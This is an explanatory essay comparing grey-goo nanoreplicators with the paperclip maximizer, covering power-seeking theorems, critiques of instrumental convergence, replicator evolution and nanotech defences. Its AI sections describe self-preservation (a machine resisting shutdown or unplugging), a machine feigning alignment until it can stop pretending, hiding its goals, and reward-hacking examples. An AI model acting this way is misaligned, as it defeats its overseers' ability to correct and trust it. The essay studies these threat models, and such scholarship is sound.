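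Trade does not save people either, because a machine in this model trades with them only as long as it gains more that way than by seizing their resources. That may be a long time if the machine is no stronger than humanity, but a much stronger machine might never trade at all.

The theorem is not mathematically difficult, as the two researchers acknowledge, and it assumes a machine that finds the best plan without error. Real machines have to approximate. The model shows what a limited machine would do if it could work out how, but not when it would begin to behave this way.

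### Asking for exactly one million paperclips

Bostrom concluded that a machine might never stop even if its goal were a fixed number of paperclips rather than "as many as possible". He considered a goal of 32 paperclips in a footnote, and a goal of a million in *Superintelligence*.

Suppose the score is 1 if exactly one million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. The machine makes them, counts them, and is left with a probability p that something is wrong. It may have miscounted, or one clip may not meet the specification. Its expected score is 1 − p. Suppose that each new check finds and corrects nine-tenths of whatever errors remain. After k checks the expected score is

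E = 1 − p / 10ᵏ

and one more check would add 0.9p / 10ᵏ. If p starts at one in a thousand, the first check adds 0.0009, the second 0.00009 and the tenth less than a trillionth. The gain never reaches zero. If the only alternative is to do nothing, which gains nothing, the machine always prefers another check, and better checks may need better sensors and larger computers.

A penalty for each check can make the machine stop. If every check subtracts a billionth of a point, the machine stops after six, because the seventh would add slightly less than that to its expected score. Bostrom includes this condition in his footnote, where he says that the machine could go on without limit "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". Checking without limit also requires that the checks be safe for the paperclips. Once the remaining doubt is one in a billion, dismantling a continent to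 build a better computer would lower the expected score if it had even a two-in-a-billion chance of damaging the clips or provoking people into destroying them. A deadline also helps, because if only the number of clips at midnight counts, nothing the machine does after midnight can affect its score.

If the goal is at least a million paperclips, the machine can reduce its uncertainty even more simply by making more. The legal philosopher John Danaher discusses this version for IEET, a technology think-tank, along with a proposal that the machine stop when it is 95% sure of success. Bostrom answered that it might not reach 95% by any method people would find sensible. Danaher was unsure what to make of such replies, because Bostrom seemed to regard the danger as serious however far-fetched the possibilities became. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that one reliable way to get a good-enough result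 is to build a second, powerful machine that pursues the goal without restraint. The arithmetic shows that a fixed number is not enough by itself, but a penalty for effort and a deadline remove much of the problem, provided designers can specify them correctly in the goal.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Chess robots and paperclips are hand-picked examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove something about goals in general, using a standard machine learning model called the Markov decision process. The model has a finite list of states, actions that move the machine between states with fixed probabilities, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

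They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s, this is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

where V\*(s) is the most reward that the machine can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, which it can no longer influence, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average runs over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front turns a total into a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A machine that somebody has switched off stays in one state for ever, and its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. A machine that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two. With n such states to choose from, the power is n / (n + 1).

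"Most goals" also needs a definition, because there are infinitely many possible goals. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. They say a statement holds for most reward functions if, for every starting function, it is true in at least as many shuffles as its opposite.

A small example shows why most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. A machine can end up switched off or in any of three other states where it could stay for ever. Only its long-run average reward matters, and each of the four states has a different reward. If the rewards are shuffled among the states, "off" gets the highest in a quarter of the shuffles, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other three-quarters. With a thousand other states, it avoids shutdown in 1,000 of every 1,001 shuffles. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning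 to the video game Pac-Man, in which a move towards a ghost leads only to the "game over" screen, while other moves keep thousands of outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

The proof covers optimal policies in finite worlds. Its main result applies to machines that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. It requires the larger set of options to contain a matching copy of the smaller one, which irregular chance events can prevent. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks hide part of the world from the machine and that trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to hold in these cases too. Turner later extended the results to many non-optimal ways of choosing a policy, including settling for a good-enough plan.

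Shuffling also gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, while designers try to pick a good one. A machine can keep its options open without taking away anyone else's. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others. The theorem supports the claim that many goals give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, but not the claim that the machine would strip the planet.

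### A wrong goal or a mislearned one

A machine could end up with a paperclip goal because its programmers misspecified what they wanted. In Bostrom's 2003 version, the machine faithfully pursues the goal they wrote. He concluded that people should be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, because they might get it.

In Yudkowsky's later account, the designers may have asked for something sensible, but training left the machine with a different goal, which it satisfies by making molecular "paperclips". These are tiny because, if every copy of a pattern counts equally, the smallest copies give the highest score per gram of matter. A one-gram steel paperclip contains about 10²² atoms. If a shape made from a thousand atoms counted as much as a whole clip, that gram would yield about 10¹⁹ of those shapes.

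*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives small examples of both failures. In one, researchers chose the wrong reward. They rewarded a simulated agent for having few dry tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. In the other, an agent learned to open chests with keys in surroundings where collecting keys was always useful. When its designers moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The reward was reasonable, but the goals of opening chests and collecting keys had produced the same behaviour in training.

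Better wording might fix a misspecified goal. It would not fix a mislearned one, because the machine isn't pursuing the words.

### Would such a clever machine be so stupid?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has attacked this whole line of thought. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes him as saying that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that ambition and cruelty are products of primate evolution, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so a machine could solve problems without wanting to dominate anybody.

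Pinker's premise is close to the orthogonality thesis, so Bostrom could accept nearly all of it. The four-step argument doesn't include a desire to dominate. The chess robot stops its builder from unplugging it because it can't win games while unplugged. To defeat the argument, Pinker would have to show that power isn't useful for achieving harmless goals.

Pinker has also made the more familiar objection that a machine able to rebuild a planet could surely understand that nobody wanted this many paperclips. Bostrom agrees that it might. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Danaher quotes, Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make people happy, and which technically achieves it in some horrible way. The machine knows what the programmers meant, but its goal is not to do what they meant. It might even use this knowledge to behave as they hoped until it was strong enough to stop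 pretending.

This reply works if designers fix the goal first and the machine gains its understanding later. Thorstad questions whether anyone would build a superintelligence that way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine told to cure cancer that gives everybody tumours to speed up its medical trials. To do this, the machine has to take a one-line instruction literally. Thorstad gave the language model GPT-4o the same aim and asked whether it would infect all living people with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

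That is reasonable evidence against the crude picture of a machine that can't interpret an instruction, but poor evidence about the machine's goals, because a system like the one Bostrom describes would give the same answer. Pinker's objection is also weaker against the mislearned version, in which the machine may fully understand the instruction but have acquired a different goal.

### Machines that do not maximize one number

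Some readers in the same online discussion objected that no sensible designer would build a maximizer. One cited the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that people "satisfice", meaning that they accept an answer that is good enough and move on to the next problem. People also have many goals and never combine them all into one score. The reader argued that everyone should stop discussing paperclip maximizers because they have little to do with how anybody will design minds. Another reader replied that human minds are messy because evolution shaped them, and that somebody writing a mind from scratch could give it a single goal. This is true, but developers train today's leading systems instead of writing them line by line, so it is little help in predicting what training will produce.

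Omohundro had a more general answer. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis would drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. According to a theorem in economics, any agent free of such flaws behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single score. Omohundro thought that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove its own flaws and so approach that ideal. Bostrom doubted that the pressure to become consistent would be so strong. An agent with slightly inconsistent beliefs loses money only to someone clever enough to exploit them, and if it doesn't expect to meet such a person, correcting them may not be worth the effort.

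Even a perfect maximizer could count people's welfare in its score. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare machines to nation-states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to foreigners' welfare. However, Benson-Tilsen and Soares extended their theorem to a machine that gives some weight to the human region, and found that it still takes resources from there if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose by spoiling the region.

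A paperclip-making machine could gain enormously by harming people. Suppose it valued the whole of humanity as highly as a trillion paperclips. At a gram each, those would weigh a million tonnes, less than the world's steelworks produce in a day. Turning the entire Earth into paperclips would yield about 6 × 10²⁷ of them. For people to be safe, the machine would have to value them above anything it could gain by harming them, or care less and less about each additional paperclip. Nation-states may hold back from conquering their neighbours partly because the gains are limited and conquest is expensive.

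### Do different goals really lead to the same means?

Philosophers have also questioned convergence itself. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that Bostrom conflates the claim that resources would be useful to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because the attempt would take up his time and probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing from first enlarging its mind or developing new technology, since either would delay the milk. This goal is still less safe than it looks, because after the delivery the machine might start checking that the milk had really arrived, as in the million-paperclip case.

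Gallow then supposes that a superintelligence gets its desires at random from the space of all possible desires, and calculates which choices it would be more likely than chance to make. He finds that it would tend to favour options that leave less to luck, preserve its present desires or give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, greater intelligence, technology or resources. Having more choices sometimes overlaps with having power, but not always. He concludes that these tendencies support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

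The result depends heavily on what counts as a random desire. In Gallow's model, a desire can rank complete ways the world might be in any order, so one that favours worlds full of machinery is no more typical than one that favours worlds without any. People are more likely to ask for cures, profits or proofs, and extra resources help with all of these. Gallow's analysis therefore weakens the claim that almost any goal leads to resource-gathering. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that many of the goals people would actually choose do so, and it does not affect the case of the paperclip maximizer, because more matter means more paperclips.

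Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Promotion could depend on whether the action makes success more probable or on how well the action fits the goal, but Sharadin argues that neither account yields the dangerous kind of convergence.

Another challenge is to the claim that a machine would protect its goal from change, which is one of its reasons to treat people as a threat. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. They argue that rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping the goal doesn't violate the requirement. A reply in the paper's LessWrong discussion suggests that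 developers will probably build machines that judge all future events by their present values anyway, as people roughly do. The paperclip maximizer is such a machine by definition, because its score covers the whole lifetime of the universe, so a plan in which it gives up paperclips next year scores badly today.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to examine the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He finds some truth in it, but thinks it may be of limited use for predicting what a machine will do.

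Thorstad accepts that power is often useful and asks how far a machine would go to get it. Thorstad (2024) challenged the leading theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, and in his 2026 paper he argues that neither they nor the informal arguments support a prediction of catastrophe. Such a prediction requires showing it is likely that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. For example, Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

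Thorstad makes the same point about misalignment. A machine that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument works only if the machine gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or has other goals that can grow large enough to outweigh it, like the machine that values humanity at a trillion paperclips. Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors of this size. The agent that hoarded keys was a very simple system, and he expects such mistakes to become rarer as training covers a wider range of situations. But he grants that a machine with dangerous goals would have good reason to hide them, which would make it hard to check whether he is right.

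## How do replication and optimization differ, and where do they join?

Grey goo and the early work of a paperclip maximizer might look much the same to someone watching a forest disappear. The difference would show when a raw material ran short. For example, replicators would be shorter of sulphur than of any other element, even if they could take each element from living things or from rock, whichever held more of it.

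A replicator short of sulphur would keep digesting leaves until it had enough. Freitas calculated that the shortage could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, and he compared it to the shortage of iron that limits how fast plankton grow in the open ocean. The replicator would not look for a remedy, because it carries only one design and the instructions for building it.

A paperclip maximizer with the same problem would look for a way round it, perhaps by finding more sulphur. Seawater is about 0.09% sulphur, so the oceans hold roughly 10¹⁸ kg, a hundred thousand times as much as all living things. The maximizer might instead redesign its machines to do without sulphur. Freitas lists one published design, for a device that positions parts very precisely, in which carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen make up more than 91% of the weight. He thought it would be very difficult, but possible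 in theory, to build a replicator almost entirely from those four elements. Finney doubted it, because most fairly large designs contain some heavier atoms, and the processes for assembling them often use other elements too. If Finney was right, even a superintelligence would find no such design and would have to get its sulphur from the sea.

Designers could also prepare a replicator for a shortage by giving it a second design in advance. Freitas imagines replicators that keep their heat output low to escape detection, and very sophisticated ones that clump together to fly faster. A replicator with enough sensors and alternative routines would begin to resemble an optimizer, so the boundary is not sharp. The two differ most on problems that no designer planned for. The table compares the simplest form of each.

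| | Grey goo | Paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| What drives growth | Each machine copies itself wherever it finds material | The machine expects growth to yield more paperclips |
| End product | More replicators, and sludge | Paperclips |
| Response to a sulphur shortage | Copying slows down | It looks for another source or another design |
| Outer limit | Whatever the replicators can digest and power, mainly the living world | All the matter it can reach, including matter in space |
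| Copying errors | Most break the machine, but a rare one could remove a safeguard | A copy with a different goal would make fewer paperclips, so the machine has a reason to prevent errors |
| Waiting or changing method | Only if designers built it in | Whenever it expects more paperclips that way |

An optimizer that can plan could convert far more matter than a replicator that feeds on living things. All living matter weighs less than a billionth as much as the Earth, and the rock beneath it supplies little energy. Freitas estimates that natural radioactivity in ordinary rock provides at most 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ watts per cubic metre, while nanomachine designs typically need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. A planner could bring energy down from the surface or collect sunlight in space, but a replicator that can only feed on leaves would stop at the soil.

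### Crabgrass and paperclips

Neither replication nor optimization has to produce anything worth having. Drexler made this point about replicators when he remarked that grey goo might be less inspiring than crabgrass, and he applied it to AI later in the same chapter of *Engines of Creation*. He wrote that advanced AI systems might gather enough knowledge and power to displace humanity, but that this would prove only that they were better at competing. The paperclip maximizer is another example, an AI that can outthink everyone but whose only goal is to make paperclips.

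In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun suggests that a civilization devoted to paperclips might be less bleak than it sounds. He writes that it would need mines, spacecraft, new science and a great deal of intelligence to coordinate them, and that it might even need play and art to keep its machines inventive. He points out that evolution selected only for reproduction, yet it produced friendship and music. He does not think this would make the loss of humanity any less of a catastrophe.

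Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* helps to explain a weakness in the comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but it did not give humans that aim. It gave them separate appetites, such as for sex and fatty food, and they later invented condoms, which allow sex without reproduction. An engineer who wanted creatures to reproduce would have given them that aim directly. A paperclip maximizer is in the engineer's position, and would give its workers a love of music only if musical workers made more paperclips. Arun's richer world therefore depends on art being useful for production, or on the machine losing control of its workers.

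Yudkowsky drew the contrast between selection and planning more generally in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a 2008 essay about how he changed his mind on AI. Natural selection is blind and has to test everything in reality, while a mind can simulate a plan and drop it if it fails. Selection could solve the sulphur problem only if some mutant happened to need less sulphur and left more descendants. An engineer could find the same design without building all the failures.

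He nevertheless described both as "optimization processes", because both narrow the future to a small part of what is possible. Natural selection optimizes in this broad sense, but it does not compare expected results as the paperclip machine does. A replicator that makes exact copies of itself neither optimizes in this sense nor compares expected results. It is closer to a computer virus, which *The Selfish Machine* treats as a marginal case of natural selection because the most infectious viruses survive, but a person designed them and they often don't mutate.

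### Copying as a means to paperclips

The quickest way to make a great many paperclips is to start by building more factories. Suppose a factory can spend each day building either a copy of itself or 1,000 paperclips, has plenty of material, and must finish in 30 days. If it makes paperclips every day, it ends up with 30,000. If it and all its copies spend the first 29 days copying, there will be about a million factories and no paperclips after 20 days, and 2²⁹ factories, or about 537 million, after 29. On the last day they will make about 537 billion paperclips, and no other schedule yields more.

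For most of that month, the best paperclip maker behaves just as grey goo does, which is why the paperclip story usually needs replicators. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing and self-reproducing space probes. He added that copying an AI program also costs almost nothing once the hardware exists. The story doesn't strictly require molecular machines, which many people doubt anyone can build, because ordinary factories that build more factories would do the same work more slowly.

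The physical limits on grey goo would apply to these replicators too, but a planner could get round some of them. When the first model ran short of sulphur, the planner could send out a second model. It could also pump waste heat into the deep ocean instead of letting it collect around the leaves.

Philip K. Dick combined copying with a production goal as early as 1955. In his story "Autofac", which Freitas and Merkle quote, a network of self-reproducing factories keeps making goods for people after a war has ended. It uses up more and more of their natural resources, and nobody can tell it that the war is over.

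An optimizer might even only accumulate means. In 2008, Yudkowsky concluded that an AI goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, including computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. The result would have been nearly as pointless as grey goo, even though a planning machine would have produced it.

### Why Bostrom ranked deliberate misuse first

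A person can also supply the planning, and Bostrom treated this as the greater danger in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He listed the ways intelligent life might suddenly die out in rough order of probability, though he offered the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm claim. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, badly programmed superintelligence fourth, an engineered disease fifth and accidental grey goo sixth.

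Bostrom put deliberate misuse first mainly because he thought destructive replicators would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against them. A malicious person could release replicators that ate, poisoned or burned the biosphere, or blocked out the sunlight. Governments would also struggle to control the technology, because making it requires neither rare isotopes nor large, conspicuous factories. Even if defences against terrorists came in time, states might race to build nanotechnological weapons. He cited an argument that this race would be less stable than the nuclear arms race, because each side would have stronger incentives to keep building and to strike first.

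Accidents ranked lower because careful engineers could prevent them, for example by avoiding self-replication or by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. Bostrom qualified this by pointing to nuclear weapons. People could have used nuclear technology only for power stations, but they built large arsenals, and missiles on hair-trigger alert carry a real risk of accidental war. Armies might handle replicators the same way.

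In one short paragraph on superintelligence, he wrote that its makers might mistakenly turn a subgoal into its highest goal, and that it might then destroy humanity if its intellectual advantage gave it the power to. He did not explain why this was less probable than nuclear war or more probable than an engineered plague, and he attached no numbers to any of the risks, so the exact rankings mean little. The gap between first and sixth place has a clearer basis, because the machines could be identical in both cases, but in the first somebody has thought about how to get past the obstacles.

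### Could replicators evolve goals?

Replicators might come to pursue goals without any planner if they mutated and natural selection went to work on them. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, a 2007 essay, he argues that copying, competition and limited resources are not enough to produce complex adaptations. He relies on an equation from the biologist George Price:

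change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

Fitness here means success at reproducing, and covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. If the machines are almost identical, or their differences barely affect how fast they copy themselves, the covariance is close to zero and the population's makeup hardly changes.

Designers can aim for replicators that don't evolve. Freitas and Merkle call the ability to evolve undesirable in manufacturing replicators, and recommend a digital, asexual system that produces the same design every generation. Yudkowsky mentions a Foresight Institute proposal to encrypt the instructions so that one wrong bit scrambles all of them. A machine with a mutation in its instructions could then build nothing.

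Machines could pass on some errors without any change to their instructions. A robot arm missing one carbon atom might build new arms missing the same atom. Yudkowsky supposes that this flaw cuts the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. Freitas's replicators would need 109 doublings to consume the biosphere, and over that period the flawed machines would increase their share of the population by less than one part in a million.

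Larger advantages would also need more time to spread than grey goo would have. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky describes a gene that lets its carriers leave 3% more offspring. If it spreads at all, it takes 768 generations on average to reach everyone in a population of 100,000. Grey goo would run out of food long before then, and a mind able to plan would require a great many such improvements.

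Yudkowsky was most frightened that nothing interesting would ever happen afterwards. Diamond machines might last so long that less than one further generation would pass before the Sun died. This assumes that the replicators don't consume each other. If they did, they would keep freeing material for new copies, and generations would continue to pass. Accurate copying would then be the main thing preventing evolution, and it would have to work for billions of years.

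A commenter on the essay raised the more immediate problem that a mutation can be disastrous without creating anything complex. Useful replicators might keep copying until a separate circuit shuts them off. A single mutant whose descendants lack a working circuit could then start grey goo. If the machines normally stop after 30 doublings, they make about a billion copies. If each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing its circuit, the chance that at least one does is about two in three. Copying errors are therefore much more likely to start grey goo than to make it intelligent.

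### Could paperclip makers turn into grey goo?

The reverse might also happen, with paperclip makers evolving into machines that mostly copy themselves. Arun imagines a society of paperclip-making machines in which no central authority enforces the goal. One machine shifts a little energy from making paperclips to copying itself, while another saves material by making smaller paperclips. The better copiers leave more descendants, until paperclip-making survives only as a useless leftover behavior, which might itself soon disappear. With a central controller, the machines would be more like the cells of one body. Some would still go rogue, as cancer cells do, and a few might survive wherever destroying them took more resources than tolerating them.

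Arun assumes that loyal machines make paperclips while they copy themselves. If they followed the 30-day schedule instead, they would copy as fast as any rogue until the last day. A rogue would gain an advantage only once the others stopped copying and it continued.

*Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that the American designer Frank Lantz released in 2017, includes the same problem. The player is an AI that begins by making paperclips one click at a time, takes over the Earth and then sends self-copying probes into space. Probes with more autonomy are more likely to undergo "value drift" and become enemies called Drifters. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, the player can equip probes for combat once there are a million Drifters. At the end of a winning game, the player scraps the probes and factories to make the last paperclips, much as the 30-day schedule leaves production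 to the end.

The game is an illustration, not a forecast. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz writes that the player is the villain and humanity is defeated almost without a fight, so the game needed another antagonist. He chose the player's own offspring, and says the choice reflects the practical demands of game design.

In the same essay Lantz paraphrases the economist Robin Hanson, who dismisses the paperclip maximizer as a cartoonish extreme because he can't imagine an evolutionary setting that would favour one. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that many competing machines would all end up maximizing paperclips, but a weaker one to Bostrom's version, in which programmers build the machine by mistake and it quite possibly has no rivals. Selection would matter in that case only if the machine's own copies began to differ.

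Random errors need not make the copies' goals differ. Each copy can check its stored goal against a 256-bit checksum, a short code calculated from the original text. A randomly damaged text would match the code about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. If every atom in the visible universe went into replicators of the size Freitas considered, there would be around 10⁷² of them. Even if every copy were damaged, the chance that any error went undetected would be less than one in ten thousand. The checksum protects the stored text, but the machinery that reads and checks it could still fail.

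Drift could also come from the copies' own decisions. A paperclip maximizer would want its copies to share its goal for the same reason it wouldn't change its own, but it would have to know how to build them that way. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Paperclips can't fight back* points out that the maximizer would have to solve the alignment problem for its own offspring, and the solution would have to work in every unexpected circumstance.

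A sulphur shortage in another solar system would be one such circumstance. A probe there might wait years for advice from home. If it could only make exact copies of itself, it would be safe from drift, but it would slow down just as grey goo does. Designing a new kind of probe could get it past the shortage, but it would then have to make sure the new probes still had the goal of making paperclips.

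## Which defences did each image make seem possible?

A replicator that follows one fixed routine cannot react to people who want to stop it. Most defences against grey goo depend on this, including those that engineers would build into the machines.

In 1999 and 2000, the Foresight Institute and a partner organization drew up safety guidelines for nanotechnology, with help from Freitas and Merkle. The guidelines' basic rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The table lists the main ways to enforce this rule and what each assumes. Freitas and Merkle describe most of these methods.

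| Safeguard | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial "vitamin" | The machine needs a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature | No copy can use a substitute |
| Broadcast instructions | The machine copies itself only while a transmitter tells it how | Only the right people control a transmitter |
| Scrambled blueprint | Any copying error turns the encrypted instructions into nonsense | The errors are in the instructions, not in the arms that carry them out |
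| Termination date | The machine stops after a set time | Every copy inherits a working clock |
| No means of travel | The machine cannot leave the place where it works | Wind, water and people do not carry it away |
| Sealed laboratory | A wall surrounds the experiment | The wall has no leaks |

Walls are good at containing microscopic devices. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* compares a wall one centimetre thick around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across to a wall kilometres thick around a person. A spark of static electricity would incinerate the device. But a device that small could escape through a crack too small to see.

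Designers can combine safeguards. In one system that Freitas and Merkle describe, tiny robotic arms on two surfaces build more arms, doubling their number with each round until the surfaces are full. The arms need ready-made parts, outside power and signals from a computer, so an arm that broke loose couldn't build anything.

A second safeguard makes a runaway much less likely if it fails independently of the first. With only one shut-off circuit that fails once in a billion copies, a billion copies would probably include a runaway. If two such safeguards must both fail, the chance of a runaway among those billion copies falls below one in ten million, even though a copy that loses one safeguard passes that loss on to its own copies. A shared flaw, such as a design error that disables both, would remove most of this benefit.

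### Satellites and a narrow ban

Built-in safeguards don't help against somebody who leaves them out, so Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on "artificial life" in the form of non-biological machines that forage and copy themselves. He exempted software simulations, which he considered essential preparation, and engineered organisms, which existing guidelines covered.

Freitas and Merkle defended this narrow ban by comparing it to the rules on explosives. Anyone can buy a highway flare, but only military specialists may handle the most powerful plastic explosives. They opposed a ban on all molecular manufacturing, and quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds on a British act of 1875 that barred private experiments with explosives and rockets. Reynolds blamed the act for the fact that Germany later bombarded London with missiles and not the reverse. The example is weak,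 because Germany's missiles came from a state programme and the British act restricted private experimenters. A better argument for the narrow ban is that few legitimate products need a machine that feeds itself outdoors.

Freitas wanted to catch cheats by having satellites watch the Earth's whole surface in infrared for fast-growing hot spots. One tonne of his 100-second replicators, spread over a square kilometre, would add about as much heat as bright sunshine. A satellite would almost certainly detect that, but if nothing else slowed the replicators, they would take only another 30 minutes to reach the mass at which waste heat limits their growth worldwide.

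Slow replicators would be harder to detect. If they copied themselves once a day and released 10 MJ per kilogram instead of 100, they would need a total mass of about 8,600 tonnes to give off as much heat. Freitas recommended sampling soil, water and air directly to find them. He also proposed a long research programme on how to recognise and destroy them.

### How large would a shield have to be?

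Drexler proposed the active shield as a defence against replicators if prevention failed. *Engines of Creation* defines it as an automated or semi-automated system that protects without threatening. His first example was a defence against nuclear missiles. It would fire only at massive flights of missiles and could be unable to tell the two sides apart, so it would obstruct any attacker, as a mountain range does. He thought shields would eventually be essential because he doubted that treaties with verifiable limits could cope with nanotechnology.

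Freitas worked out a condition for holding an attack steady. Suppose the attackers have a total mass B and a replication time τ, so they add B/τ every second. The defenders have a total mass G and don't copy themselves. If the individual machines on both sides weigh the same, and a defender takes a time t_d to find and destroy one attacker, the defenders remove G/t_d every second. They can hold the attackers steady if

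G ≥ (t_d / τ) × B

If τ is 100 seconds and t_d is 10 seconds, the defenders need a tenth of the attackers' mass. A satellite might spot the replicators when they weigh a tonne, at which point 100 kg of defenders would be needed. Half an hour later, the attackers would weigh 50 million tonnes and the defenders would need to weigh 5 million tonnes.

Freitas expected t_d to be much shorter than τ because destroying a complicated machine is easier than building one. Defenders can also build up stocks beforehand, and they don't have to copy themselves while they fight. He wanted defenders to attack while the replicators were still multiplying, because replicators that had finished could use all their capacity for destruction.

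The difficulty is that t_d includes the time it takes to find an attacker, which grows as attackers become scarce. Freitas's plan for clearing "gray dust" out of the air shows how much this matters. From each of a million sites, people would launch 88 kg of tiny flying machines carrying pieces of a net with holes 460 nanometres wide. Together the pieces would cover the Earth and sink through the atmosphere in about 24 hours. If each sweep lasts a time T and catches a fraction c of the dust, and the survivors multiply freely, the dust declines only if

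(1 − c) × e^(T/τ) < 1

Freitas's dust copies itself in about 2,750 seconds, so a 24-hour sweep gives it time for 31 rounds of copying. The net would have to catch all but about one machine in 40 trillion. Freitas estimates that the world's insects could be carrying 10¹⁶ dust machines in their airways when the dust first became detectable. If these got back into the air and nothing stopped them, they could darken the sky again in about 20 hours.

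He thought the net would catch up because dust thick enough to block the sun stops growing exponentially. This slowdown helps with the first sweep, but once the sky clears, the survivors can multiply freely again. His faster version, with 10,000 times as much netting, would filter the whole atmosphere in 15 minutes and would have to catch only 28% of the dust on each pass. A shield therefore has to search everywhere in less than about one replication time, or catch almost everything on each pass.

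Freitas also imagined 10²¹ microscopic monitors that would inspect nearly every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. They would fit in 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, about a thousandth of humanity's power consumption. If a large redwood contained one milligram of replicators, the monitors would find the first sign of them within a tenth of a second. This routine patrol could detect an outbreak, but stopping it would take many more monitors. At a replication time of 100 seconds, the milligram could consume the tree in about 40 minutes. To keep up, the defenders would need roughly one monitor for every cell in the tree, or about 50 kg of them, well before then.

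### Joy's objection

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, thought a shield would be as dangerous as the replicators. In a 2000 essay for Wired, he wrote that nothing could prevent Drexler's shield from developing "autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere. Later that year, he said Freitas's version seemed "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it".

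Freitas's figures partly support Joy. Monitors that can inspect every cell in a year could also kill every cell as quickly, if killing takes no longer than inspecting. Random mistakes would do little harm, since monitors that wrongly killed one cell in a million would destroy only a millionth of plant and animal tissue each year. A systematic mistake would be much worse, because monitors that mistook some ordinary plant tissue for a replicator would make the same mistake everywhere.

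Joy proposed "relinquishment" instead, under which humanity would stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and limit its pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the 1972 treaty against them. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder for nanotechnology, whose commercial and military uses are difficult to separate. His precedent is also less encouraging than he suggests, because the Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme.

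Freitas and Merkle replied in 2004 that attempts to block the research would fail, and would mainly slow the responsible groups who might develop defences. They argued that anyone who built offensive replicators anyway would then meet no resistance. By late 2003 Joy himself was saying that people should "give the good guys a head start".

The reply is a good argument against relying on a ban alone, but it doesn't address the autoimmune problem. Freitas's preference for defenders that cannot copy themselves partly solves that problem, because a faulty defender couldn't multiply and its operators could stop making new ones. They would still need a way to recall the trillions already in the air.

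### Factories instead of replicators

By 2004 Drexler thought that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposed factories in which the molecular machinery stays fixed in place. Such a factory could not move around, feed on natural resources or evolve through small mutations. The Center, as quoted by Freitas and Merkle, said that the tiny fabricators inside it would be inert if removed or unplugged.

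Production could still grow exponentially if factories made the parts for more factories, but each doubling would need more purified chemicals, electricity and floor space, and someone would have to decide to go ahead. Drexler had originally wanted self-copying assemblers because one tiny machine could build so little, but that reason no longer applied if factories could build more factories.

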